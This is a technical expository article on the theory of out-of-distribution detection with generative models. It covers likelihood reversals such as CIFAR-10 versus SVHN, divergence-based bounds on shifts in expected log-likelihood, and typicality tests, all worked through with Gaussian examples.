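# Theoretical guarantees on out-of-distribution detection with learned generative models

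## What a generative model assigns to an input, and what a guarantee would have to say

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning system's training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier, which should reject a selfie instead of naming a dish. The term dates from 2017, but engineers had long worked on much the same problem under the names novelty detection and anomaly detection.

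One approach uses a generative model, which is trained on samples to approximate their distribution. The model assigns a probability or a density to every possible input, including inputs that resemble nothing in the training set. The obvious detector flags any input whose value falls below a threshold. It needs no out-of-distribution examples, and probability theory appears to justify it. How much of that theory applies to learned models of images is harder to determine and depends on some distinctions that are easy to confuse.

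### The basic quantities

Let P be the true distribution of the training data, P_θ the learned distribution with parameters θ, and p_θ its density or probability function. In-distribution inputs come from P, and OOD inputs come from some other distribution Q. The score of an input x is its log-likelihood, log p_θ(x), measured in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. (Statisticians reserve the word "likelihood" for a function of the parameters with the data held fixed; the OOD literature applies it to inputs.)

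Suppose only three inputs exist, A, B and C. P gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, Q gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the model is perfect, so P_θ = P. The entropy H(P), the average of −log p(x) under P, is 0.90 nats. The KL divergence KL(Q||P), the average of log q(x)/p(x) under Q, is 0.77 nats. The divergence is not symmetric, since KL(P||Q) is 0.60 nats, but it is zero only if the distributions agree. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, which here is 0.5, for the event "C occurs".

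A detector that flags only C, the least probable input, wrongly flags 10% of in-distribution inputs (its false-alarm rate) and correctly flags 60% of OOD inputs (its power). Both rates depend on the threshold. The AUROC, the area under the curve of power against false-alarm rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. In the example it is 0.78, compared with 0.5 for chance.

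The support of a distribution is the region where it places its probability. If Q also produced a fourth input D, outside the support of P, KL(Q||P) would be infinite and the perfect model would detect every D without a false alarm. If the foreign source instead emits only A, its average log-likelihood is −0.51, against −0.90 for genuine data. The detector that flags C then detects none of the foreign inputs, and the AUROC drops to 0.30, even though the model has no error.

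With continuous data the model returns a density, which is probability per unit of volume and must be integrated over a region to give a probability. Densities therefore depend on units. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and rescaling the pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 adds about 17,000 nats to every log-likelihood. The ranking of images stays the same because they all have the same number of coordinates. When inputs differ in their number of features, even the ranking can change. *Model-based Classification and Novelty Detection For Point Pattern Data* (2017) gives an example in which switching to centimetres reverses the verdict on the same data. A nonlinear change of coordinates can also reorder inputs of equal dimension, which *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) illustrates with a single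 variable. Entropy also depends on the coordinates and can be negative. For example, a uniform distribution on an interval of length one half has entropy −0.69 nats. KL divergence and total variation do not change under an invertible change of coordinates, which is one reason theorists prefer them.

### What maximum likelihood minimises

Training by maximum likelihood chooses the θ that makes the average of log p_θ(x) over the training samples as large as possible. With more and more samples this average approaches the expectation under P, which splits into two parts:

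E_P[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(P||P_θ) − H(P).

The entropy does not depend on θ, so raising the likelihood of the training data is the same as lowering KL(P||P_θ). *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) gives the corresponding identity for data from another distribution Q, E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(Q||P_θ) − H(Q). Neither term on the right appears in the training objective.

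The training objective constrains the model very little away from the data. For example, a model that mixes 99% of the true distribution P with 1% of some other distribution Q has a divergence KL(P||P_θ) of at most −log 0.99, about 0.01 nats for a whole image. Spread over 3,072 coordinates, that is 0.000005 bits per coordinate, far below the third decimal place at which researchers usually compare such models. Yet the model's log-likelihood for any input x from Q is at least log q(x) − 4.6 nats, however improbable x is under P. This can happen because KL(P||P_θ) averages errors under P, so even large errors add almost nothing where P places almost no probability.

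### Four families of models

Autoregressive models express the probability of an image as a product of conditional probabilities, one for each pixel value given the values before it. A network outputs each conditional distribution, so the model can compute the product exactly. PixelCNN, the standard example for images, treats pixel values as discrete, so it assigns each image a probability rather than a density.

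A normalizing flow is an invertible function f that carries an image x to a point z = f(x) of the same dimension, where a simple density p_z, usually Gaussian, applies. The change-of-variables formula gives the density of the image:

log p_θ(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives measures how much f stretches volume near x. It would be slow to compute for a general function in 3,072 dimensions, so designers build flows from layers whose determinants are easy to compute. A typical layer copies half of the coordinates, then scales and shifts the other half by amounts that a network computes from the copied half, so its determinant is the product of the scale factors. Flows give exact densities, but pixels are discrete, so researchers usually add a little noise to the training images, which turns the density into a lower bound on the probability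 of the discrete image.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) draws a latent code z from a simple distribution p(z) and passes it through a decoder network, which outputs a distribution over images. The likelihood of x is an integral over all codes, and for a neural decoder nobody can evaluate that integral in closed form. A second network, the encoder, proposes a distribution r(z|x) over plausible codes, and training maximises the lower bound

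log p_θ(x) ≥ E_r[log p_θ(x|z)] − KL(r(z|x)||p(z)).

The gap between the two sides varies from input to input, so a ranking by the bound need not be the ranking by likelihood.

Diffusion models add Gaussian noise to the data step by step and train a network to predict that noise, so that the process can be run backwards from pure noise to an image. The variational training objective again gives only a lower bound on the log-likelihood, but Järve and colleagues explain how to compute the log-likelihood itself from the same network. The network defines an ordinary differential equation, the probability-flow equation, which carries each input along a deterministic path to a point under a Gaussian. Integrating the change of volume along the path gives the log-likelihood, much as the determinant does in a flow. The result is exact except for errors from the numerical solver and from a randomised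 estimate of the volume term.

"Exact" is a statement about computation only. A flow returns log p_θ(x) without approximation however badly P_θ fits P.

### Bishop's rule

The idea of flagging low-density inputs goes back at least to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Companies hesitated to rely on neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and novel inputs were an important potential source of errors. Bishop proposed a quantitative measure of novelty and demonstrated it on monitoring oil flow in multiphase pipelines. Later authors took from this work the one-sided rule of estimating the density of the training inputs and distrusting the network only where that density falls below a threshold.

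Flagging low-density inputs as novel can be justified by assuming that novel inputs have constant density over the region in question. Let novel inputs make up a share π of all inputs and have density p_out. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that x is novel are π p_out(x) to (1−π) p(x). If p_out is constant, these odds depend on x only through 1/p(x), and thresholding the density is the best possible decision rule. Järve and colleagues extend the result to the AUROC through the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the test that thresholds the ratio p_out(x)/p(x) has the highest power among all tests with a given false-alarm rate. When p_out is constant, this ratio ranks inputs in the same order as 1/p(x).

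*Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009) argues that most work on the problem implicitly assumes uniformly distributed novelties, and that the resulting methods can do arbitrarily badly when the novelties are far from uniform and overlap with the normal data. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes scoring by likelihood as equivalent to training a classifier to tell the data from uniform noise. For images, uniform noise looks like television static, and few people worry that a vision system will receive that as input.

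### The reversal of 2018

For some years after deep generative models became good at images, researchers widely expected Bishop's rule to work with them. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this expectation with Glow, then among the best normalizing flows. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10, small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and computed its likelihoods for SVHN, photographs of house numbers with the same image size. They trained another on Fashion-MNIST, greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The scores below are in bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of coordinates, so lower scores mean higher likelihoods.

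| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same set | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Foreign set (SVHN; MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| One constant image (grey; black) | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random images | 15.773 | 8.686 |

Both foreign sets receive higher likelihoods than the data the model was fitted to. Summed over the 3,072 coordinates of an image, the log-likelihood of SVHN images exceeds that of CIFAR-10 test images by about 2,290 nats on average. The whole histogram of SVHN scores is shifted to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram, so outliers do not explain the difference. A detector that flags low likelihoods therefore performs worse than chance on these pairs.

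The random images are the closest in the experiment to Bishop's uniform novelties, and the model assigns them by far the lowest likelihoods in the table. The rule therefore works on the kind of input for which theory justifies it, but house numbers are a different kind of input.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same likelihood reversal with a PixelCNN, a VAE, and Glow models trained on CelebA's face photographs and on ImageNet, though the ImageNet model gave CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 only modestly higher likelihoods than ImageNet. Averaging the likelihoods of five independently trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. The likelihood curves for the two datasets never crossed during training, so stopping early would not have helped. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods than SVHN, as expected, so the effect runs in only one direction.

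A year later, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) stated the puzzle more sharply by asking why models do not generate the inputs to which they assign such high density. Images sampled from the CIFAR-10 model do not look like house numbers, and the Fashion-MNIST model never produces the all-black image, although it gives that image its highest density. Proposed explanations include the difference between density and probability, the low entropy of simple images, and errors of fit, and researchers still disagree about them.

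### What a guarantee can limit

Theorems in this field bound different quantities. Some show that if Q lies within a stated divergence of P, the average of log p_θ under Q differs from its average under P by at most a given number of nats. Others limit false alarms, so that the detector flags in-distribution inputs with probability at most α. A guarantee of power specifies a class of OOD distributions and a minimum fraction of inputs that the detector will flag from every distribution in the class. Users of a detector mostly want power, which the first two kinds of bound do not guarantee, even together.

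The false-alarm limit is easy to meet. Setting the threshold at the 5th percentile of scores from a large held-out sample of in-distribution data will flag about 5% of future in-distribution inputs. This requires neither knowledge of Q nor a good model. A detector that ignores its input and flags 5% of cases at random meets the same limit, but its power is only 5% against every alternative. In multiple testing, where the aim is to limit the share of false alarms among the flagged cases, the limit can likewise be met without a good score, but the choice of score determines the power. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (2022) proves that the likelihood ratio is the optimal choice.

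A Gaussian example illustrates the gap. Suppose P is the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and the model matches P exactly. Then log p(x) = −2,823 − ||x||²/2, where ||x|| is the distance of x from the origin. In-distribution scores average −4,359 nats with a standard deviation of 39, so flagging inputs that score below −4,424 gives a 5% false-alarm rate.

Drawing from P and replacing every coordinate with its absolute value gives a foreign source Q. Distances from the origin do not change, so the scores have exactly the same distribution under Q as under P. The score movement is zero, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate also has 5% power. Checking the signs would separate the sources almost perfectly, because Q never produces a negative coordinate, while P produces an input without one with probability only 2^−3,072. The total variation between them is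 1 − 2^−3,072, and KL(Q||P) is 2,129 nats.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that this extends beyond the Gaussian and the likelihood. For any single-number score computed from one input, even with full knowledge of P, there are distributions other than P against which the power equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, unless the score practically determines the input. A guarantee of power therefore has to specify which Q it covers. Bishop's uniform novelties are one such class, though not a very useful one for images.

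The one-sided detector flags only low scores, so a shift that raises scores is no easier for it to detect than one that leaves them unchanged. Shrinking every draw from P towards the origin by a tenth raises the average score by 292 nats, more than seven standard deviations, and the detector flags almost none of the shrunken draws.

An upper limit on how far the average score moves can count against detection, because it limits how far the scores of foreign inputs can separate from those of normal ones. In the Gaussian example, if a theorem shows that the average score falls by at most 10 nats, and the spread stays at 39, then the power at a 5% false-alarm rate cannot exceed roughly 8%. A guarantee of detection would have to show that the average score moves in a known direction by at least some amount that is large compared with the spread.

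## How far the expected log-likelihood can move when the data change

A likelihood detector needs the gap E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] to be positive and large, so that in-distribution inputs from P score well above out-of-distribution inputs from Q on average. The exact formula for this gap contains quantities that are unknown for real images. Theorists therefore also prove upper bounds on the gap that require less information, usually a divergence between P and Q and some property of the log-likelihoods.

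### An exact formula for the gap

For any x to which both Q and the model give positive density,

−log p_θ(x) = log [q(x)/p_θ(x)] − log q(x).

Averaging over Q turns the first term on the right into KL(Q||P_θ) and the second into H(Q), which proves the earlier formula for foreign data. The same step with P in place of Q proves the one for training data. Subtracting one from the other leaves

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q||P_θ) − KL(P||P_θ) + H(Q) − H(P).

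In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) use the identity in this form and assume that both divergences exist. The identity also requires the entropies to be finite.

KL(Q||P_θ) is never negative, so it moves the gap in the direction required for detection. It is large when the model assigns low density to regions where Q has most of its probability. Training reduces only KL(P||P_θ), the model's error of fit. The difference H(Q) − H(P) compares how spread out Q and P are. It does not depend on the model, can have either sign, and is the only term that a change of coordinates can alter.

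If the model is perfect, the second divergence is zero, and foreign inputs score higher on average exactly when KL(Q||P) is less than H(P) − H(Q). In the three-input example, the source that emits only A meets this condition. Its divergence from P is 0.51 nats, its entropy is zero and H(P) is 0.90 nats, so the gap is −0.39 nats. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem attribute the likelihood reversal in image models to the same entropy term.

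The identity also guarantees that some other sources score lower on average than the training data. Since KL(Q||P_θ) cannot be negative, the gap is at least H(Q) − H(P) − KL(P||P_θ). A source must therefore score lower on average if its entropy exceeds H(P) by more than the model's error of fit, KL(P||P_θ). Uniform noise over 256 pixel values is the extreme case. Its entropy is 8 bits per coordinate, so no model can give it an average score better than 8 bits per dimension. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images. Any model with that test score must score uniform noise at least 4.5 bits per dimension worse on average. (The measured difference for random images was 12.3.) The guarantee does not cover sources with less entropy than the training data, and simple images are presumably among them.

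### The shrunken Gaussian

Shrinking every draw from the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions by a tenth gives Q = N(0, 0.81 I), because variance scales with the square of 0.9. The earlier calculation put the resulting rise in the average score at 292 nats, and the identity shows where it comes from. The general formula for the divergence between two Gaussians, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, take as their starting point, reduces here to

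KL(Q||P) = (3,072/2) × (0.81 − 1 − ln 0.81) = 31.83 nats.

The entropy difference H(Q) − H(P) is (3,072/2) × ln 0.81 = −323.67 nats. The model is perfect, so its fit error is zero and the gap is 31.83 − 323.67 = −291.84 nats. A direct calculation agrees. The log-density is a constant minus half the squared distance from the origin, and the average squared distance falls from 3,072 to 2,488.32, so the average score rises by half that drop, or 291.84 nats.

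A gap between averages does not by itself say how individual inputs rank, since a few extreme scores could produce it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem close this hole with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. Let μ be the amount by which the foreign average exceeds the genuine one, and let σ² be the sum of the two score variances. Then a random foreign input outscores an independent random genuine input with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the Gaussian example the score variances are 1,536 under P and 1,008 under Q, which makes the probability at least 97%. The AUROC of the low-likelihood detector is therefore at most 0.03. (Chebyshev's inequality is cautious here, because the averages lie 5.8 joint standard deviations apart and the true AUROC is practically zero.)

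For other models, Nalisnick and colleagues estimate the gap from means and variances. They replace log p_θ with its second-order expansion around a point x₀. If both sources have their mean at x₀, the constant and linear terms cancel and

E_Q[log p_θ] − E_P[log p_θ] ≈ ½ Tr{∇² log p_θ(x₀) (Σ_Q − Σ_P)},

where Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariance matrices, ∇² is the matrix of second derivatives, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For the shrunken Gaussian this is exact, because the log-density is quadratic. The second derivatives are −1, each variance falls by 0.19, and half of 3,072 × 0.19 is 291.84 again.

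Nalisnick and colleagues applied the formula to a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. Its log-density then curves downwards in every colour channel, whatever the parameter values, so the source with smaller variances should score higher. With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the variances summed over all positions are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for the three channels of CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. The formula thus predicts that SVHN will score higher than CIFAR-10, and the trained model did show this reversal. The total SVHN variance is 82% of the CIFAR-10 variance, close to the 81% in the Gaussian example, but the sizes of the effects are not close, since the ordinary Glow model had a gap of about 2,290 nats. Real pixels depend strongly on their neighbours, and Nalisnick and colleagues call the expansion crude. It predicts which source will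 score higher but gives no limit on its error.

### Bounded scores and total variation

Suppose that log p_θ(x) always lies between two numbers a and b. Subtracting a from every score leaves the gap unchanged and makes all scores lie between 0 and b − a. The gap is then the integral of these shifted scores against p − q. The regions where p exceeds q contribute at most b − a times the excess probability there, which is the total variation TV(P, Q), and the other regions contribute nothing positive. Exchanging P and Q gives the same limit in the other direction, so

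|E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ]| ≤ (b − a) TV(P, Q) ≤ (b − a) √(KL(Q||P)/2).

The last step is Pinsker's inequality. (Some authors, among them Agrawal and Horel (2020), in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, define total variation as twice the quantity used here, which changes the constants.)

The bound does not apply to the running example because Gaussian log-densities have no lower limit. A model of discrete pixels can satisfy the assumption by design. If each conditional distribution is a mixture of 99% network output and 1% uniform probability over the 256 values, no pixel value can have a probability below 0.01/256. Each pixel's log-probability then varies by at most about 10 nats, and the log-likelihood of a whole image varies by at most about 31,000 nats.

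That range makes the result weak. Total variation never exceeds 1, and Pinsker's inequality gives no tighter limit once the divergence reaches 2 nats for the whole image. The divergence in the Gaussian example is 31.8 nats, so the result only limits the gap to the full range of 31,000 nats, which the gap could not exceed anyway.

### Smooth scores and Wasserstein distance

Total variation does not depend on how far apart two inputs are. If a source shifts every image slightly, the total variation can jump to 1 even though a smooth score would barely change. The Wasserstein distance W₁(P, Q) accounts for distance because it is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn P into Q.

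The matching assumption is that log p_θ is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that the scores of any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. Pair each draw x from P with a draw y from Q in any way that preserves both distributions. The gap equals the average of log p_θ(x) − log p_θ(y) over the pairs, which is at most L times the average distance between partners. Choosing the best pairing gives

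|E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ]| ≤ L · W₁(P, Q).

Kim and Yoon prove the bound this way and then remark that practical distributions are far from having a Lipschitz log-likelihood. Even the standard Gaussian fails the condition, because the gradient of its log-density at x is −x. The size of this gradient grows without limit, so no single L works everywhere.

One remedy is to let the permitted slope grow with distance from the origin. *Wasserstein continuity of entropy and outer bounds for interference channels* (2015) does this for problems in information theory by integrating the gradient along the straight line between two points. For the standard Gaussian, the log-likelihoods of x and y then differ by at most ||x − y|| times the average of ||x|| and ||y||. Taking root mean squares over all pairs gives a limit of W₂(P, Q) times the average of the two sources' root-mean-square distances from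 the origin, where W₂ is the Wasserstein distance computed from squared distances. In the running example, W₂ is 5.54 and the distances from the origin are 55.4 and 49.9. The limit is 291.84 nats, which equals the actual change in expected log-likelihood. This method requires knowing how fast the gradient grows, which a formula gives for a Gaussian but not for a deep network.

### The chi-square bound

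A bound that requires only a finite variance comes from reweighting. The average of any score f under Q equals its average under P with weights q/p, so

E_Q[f] − E_P[f] = E_P[(q/p − 1)(f − E_P[f])].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the absolute value of the right-hand side by √(χ²(Q||P) · Var_P(f)), where the chi-square divergence χ²(Q||P) is the average of (q/p − 1)² under P. Statisticians call this the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound.

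This bound doesn't require the scores to be bounded or smooth, and the variance of log p_θ is easy to estimate from genuine data. In high dimension, though, the χ² divergence becomes enormous. For sources with independent coordinates, 1 + χ² is the product of its values for the individual coordinates, whereas KL divergence is a sum. Each coordinate of the shrunken Gaussian contributes a factor of only 1.0186, but the product over 3,072 coordinates is about 3 × 10²⁴. The bound then allows the average score to move by 7 × 10¹³ nats, when it actually moves by 292.

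Gourgoulias, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2017), in *How biased is your model?*, give this poor scaling as a reason to abandon both the chi-square bound and Pinsker's inequality for high-dimensional models. They studied the error that arises when engineers compute an average under an approximate model instead of the true one. The same mathematics applies here, with the foreign source in place of the true model.

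### Change of measure

Their alternative rests on the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for any function g whose exponential has a finite average under P:

E_Q[g] ≤ KL(Q||P) + log E_P[e^g].

*On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proves in a few lines that log E_P[e^g] ≥ E_Q[g] − KL(Q||P). Multiplying by p/q to turn the average under P into one under Q shows that E_P[e^g] is at least E_Q[exp(g − log(q/p))]. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so this is at least exp(E_Q[g] − KL(Q||P)). Taking logarithms gives the result.

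To obtain a limit on the score, let f = log p_θ and choose g = λ(f − E_P[f]) for a positive number λ. The remaining ingredient is a concentration assumption, that

log E_P[exp(λ(f − E_P[f]))] ≤ λ²v/2 for every λ > 0.

Scores with this property have sub-Gaussian upper tails with variance factor v. High scores are then at most about as common as they would be under a Gaussian with variance v. Substituting and dividing by λ gives

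E_Q[f] − E_P[f] ≤ KL(Q||P)/λ + λv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 KL(Q||P)/v), where it equals √(2v KL(Q||P)).

For the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the logarithm on the left of the assumption is 1,536(λ − ln(1 + λ)), which is at most 1,536 λ²/2. The assumption therefore holds with v = 1,536. No smaller v is possible, because v must be at least the variance of the scores, which is also 1,536. The bound for the shrunken Gaussian is √(2 × 1,536 × 31.83) = 312.7 nats, 7% above the true rise of 291.84 nats.

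The bound stays useful in high dimensions because it grows at the same rate as the true movement. Both v and the divergence are proportional to the number of coordinates here, so the square root of their product is too. When v equals the variance of the scores, the average score can rise by at most √(2 KL(Q||P)) standard deviations, in any dimension. For example, a source whose divergence from P is at most half a nat over the whole image can raise the average by at most one standard deviation.

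The remaining 7% comes from the Gaussian approximation to the tail. Gourgoulias and colleagues prove that the limit is exact when it uses the true value of log E_P[exp(λ(f − E_P[f]))]. They also show that, among all sources within a given divergence of P, the one that raises the average of f most has a density proportional to p(x)e^{cf(x)} for some c > 0. With f = log p, this is p(x)^{1+c}. Raising a Gaussian density to this power gives a narrower Gaussian, and c = 0.235 gives variance 0.81. The shrunken Gaussian is therefore the worst case at its divergence of 31.83 nats, and no source within that divergence of P can raise the average log-likelihood by more than 291.84.

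#### Falling scores

The assumption about upper tails limits only how much the score can rise. If the inequality also holds for negative λ, the same limit applies to falls. *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2020) proves the two directions by applying Donsker–Varadhan to the centred function and to its negative. *Semi-supervised Batch Learning From Logged Data* (2022) proves both in one step, using the fact that a quadratic in λ that is never negative cannot have a positive discriminant.

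Log-likelihoods often fail the two-sided assumption. At λ = −1, the quantity to control contains E_P[1/p_θ]. For a perfect model, this expectation is the integral of p/p over the support, which equals the support's volume. If that volume is infinite, a perfect density model's scores cannot be sub-Gaussian on the lower side. In the Gaussian example, stretching P to a variance of about 1.218 gives a source that also lies 31.8 nats from P, but its average score is 334 nats lower, more than the 312.7 nats the square-root formula would allow. The drop is still bounded for the Gaussian, but the formula for the bound is longer.

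#### Where the variance factor comes from

The exact bound involves the average of an exponential. Rare large values dominate that average, so estimating it from samples takes a great deal of data. Gourgoulias and colleagues therefore replace it with a concentration inequality, which can give a tighter bound when more is known about the scores.

If the scores are known only to lie between a and b, Hoeffding's lemma gives v = (b − a)²/4. The change-of-measure bound then becomes (b − a)√(KL(Q||P)/2), and applying it to a function that is 1 on an event and 0 elsewhere proves Pinsker's inequality. Gourgoulias and colleagues print a constant twice as large, but the version of the lemma they quote yields the constant given here. Bennett's inequality is tighter because it also uses the mean and a limit on the variance.

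Independence helps far more. If the coordinates are independent under P and changing coordinate k alone moves the score by at most d_k, then v can be a quarter of the sum of the d_k², whereas Hoeffding's lemma would give a quarter of the square of the sum of the d_k. If the discrete pixels in the earlier example, whose log-probabilities vary by about 10 nats each, are independent both in reality and in the model, the limit on the score movement at a divergence of 31.8 nats drops from 31,000 nats to about 2,240. Pixels in natural images are not independent, so this calculation illustrates how much concentration can help but does not give a usable limit for photographs.

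Agrawal and Horel ask how small the divergence between two distributions can be when the average of a given function differs between them by a known amount. Their general result recovers Pinsker's inequality, its sub-Gaussian extension and the chi-square bound. They also recall a theorem of Bobkov and Götze that relates the Wasserstein distance to concentration. For every distribution Q, the distance W₁ between Q and a fixed P is at most a constant times the square root of the KL divergence of Q from P, exactly when all functions with Lipschitz constant 1 are sub-Gaussian under P with a common variance factor.

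The inequalities imply that if the average log-likelihood rises by Δ nats, then KL(Q||P) is at least Δ²/(2v). A large rise in the average therefore proves that the source has changed. For the shrunken Gaussian, the lower bound is 27.7 nats, and the true divergence is 31.8 nats.

### Large divergence without any movement

The converse fails for the source Q that replaces every coordinate of a Gaussian draw from P with its absolute value. Its density is 2^3,072 times that of P where all coordinates are positive, and zero elsewhere, so KL(Q||P) is 3,072 ln 2, or 2,129 nats. The entropy of Q is lower than that of P by the same amount, so the two terms of the identity cancel. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the scores have the same distribution under both sources.

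The inequalities still allow large changes in the average score. Each entry in the table is the largest rise, in nats, that a bound allows.

| Bound | Property of log p that it uses | Shrunken Gaussian (true rise 291.8) | Absolute values (true rise 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Bounded range | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Wasserstein, with growing gradient | Gradient −x | 291.8 | More than 2,450 |
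| Chi-square | Finite variance | 7 × 10¹³ | About 10⁴⁶⁴ |
| Change of measure, v = 1,536 | Sub-Gaussian upper tail | 312.7 | 2,558 |
| Change of measure, exact | Full exponential average | 291.8 | 1,380 |

At this divergence the square-root formula is no longer informative, because its limit is 2,558 nats and log p can never be more than 1,536 nats above its average. The exact version still gives the worst case, 1,380 nats, which a Gaussian shrunk to a variance of about 0.10 attains. The source of absolute values is just as far from P in KL divergence but leaves the expected log-likelihood unchanged.

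The divergence can be larger still if Q is the distribution of images from a jammed camera that returns one fixed image with slight sensor noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each coordinate, and the fixed image is far enough from the origin that the noisy copies have an average squared distance from it of 3,072, as under P. The average score then exactly equals that of genuine data, but KL(Q||P) is 3,072 ln 100, about 14,147 nats, and the entropy is lower by the same amount. Reducing the noise further makes the divergence arbitrarily large, and adjusting the fixed image slightly keeps the average scores equal.

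In both cases, Q differs from P in ways that do not affect the log-likelihood. Even with a perfect model, a source can redistribute probability among inputs of equal density, which increases the KL divergence without changing the distribution of scores. So although a small divergence limits how far the average log-likelihood can rise, a large divergence need not change it. These upper bounds therefore cannot guarantee a detector's power without a further assumption that rules out sources that change the data but not the scores.

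## Testing whether a likelihood is typical

A large rise in the average log-likelihood proves that the source of the data has changed, but Bishop's rule ignores it because the rule flags only low scores. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed flagging unusually high scores as well. The case for this is strong because inputs drawn from P rarely score far above or below the range measured on held-out data. The argument does not depend on why a foreign input scores high, so it applies whether the model is perfect or badly wrong about that input.

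In the Gaussian example, genuine scores have a standard deviation of 39.2 nats, so a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags scores more than 76.8 nats from the average. It catches practically every draw from the shrunken Gaussian, whose scores average 291.8 nats too high. It has less power against low scores than a one-sided test, because its lower threshold is 76.8 nats below the average instead of 64.5. Against a source that lowers all scores by 100 nats, its power is 72%, compared with 82% for the one-sided test.

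### Typical sets and the Gaussian annulus

The density of the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is highest at the origin, where log p is 1,536 nats above its average. Draws practically never land near the origin, because there is so little volume there. The volume of a thin shell at distance r from the origin is proportional to r^3,071, and the density falls as e^(−r²/2). Their product peaks at r = 55.4, which is therefore the most likely distance for a draw. The distances have a standard deviation of about 0.7, and the probability of a draw within 50 of the origin is below one in ten trillion. This concentration is known as the Gaussian annulus theorem. Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate it with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image, which has the highest density even though samples from the Gaussian never look like it.

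Information theory has a general version of the shell. For N independent draws from P, the typical set contains the sequences for which the average of −log p(x_i) lies within ε of the entropy H of P. By the law of large numbers, this average converges to H, so the typical set has probability close to 1 for large N. This result is called the asymptotic equipartition property. Every typical sequence has a probability between e^(−N(H+ε)) and e^(−N(H−ε)), so the set has at most e^(N(H+ε)) members, since their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. For densities, the same argument limits the set's volume. The single most probable sequence usually lies outside the set.

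The theorem applies to long sequences of independent draws, but a detector often has only one image. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore treat the coordinates of the image as the sequence, which is valid if the likelihood is a product over coordinates. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent, so some other property would have to keep the score of a single image close to the average score.

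### Concentration without independence

Log-concavity is one such property. A density f is log-concave if log f is a concave function, which means that the density halfway between two points is at least the geometric mean of the densities at those points. Gaussian and exponential densities qualify, as does the uniform density on any convex region. Bobkov and Madiman (2011), in *Concentration of the Information in Data with Log-Concave Distributions*, proved that for every log-concave density on n-dimensional space and every t > 0,

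P(|log f(X) − E log f(X)| ≥ t√n) ≤ 2e^(−t/16).

For t up to 2√n, Bobkov and Madiman also proved the bound 3e^(−t²/16), which falls much faster. The constants do not depend on f. The scale √n is right because log f(X) is a sum of n independent terms when the coordinates are independent. They point out that without some such assumption there is no reason to expect concentration.

Their constants are too loose to be of use for small images. In 3,072 dimensions, the faster bound still allows a deviation of 291.8 nats with probability 53%. Fradelizi, Madiman and Wang (2015), in *Optimal Concentration of Information Content for Log-Concave Densities*, gave a short proof of the best possible variance bound, which Nguyen and Wang had found independently in their doctoral theses:

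Var(log f(X)) ≤ n.

The earlier method bounded Var(log f(X)) by about 1,000n. The new proof uses the function G(α) = αⁿ ∫ f(x)^α dx. Writing f = e^(−U) with U convex and substituting x = z/α turns G(α) into the integral of exp(−αU(z/α)) over z. This integrand is log-concave in z and α together, and integrating over z preserves log-concavity, so log G is concave. Its second derivative at α = 1 is Var(log f(X)) − n, so the variance is at most n. Independent exponential variables attain this bound, while for a Gaussian the variance of log f(X) is n/2.

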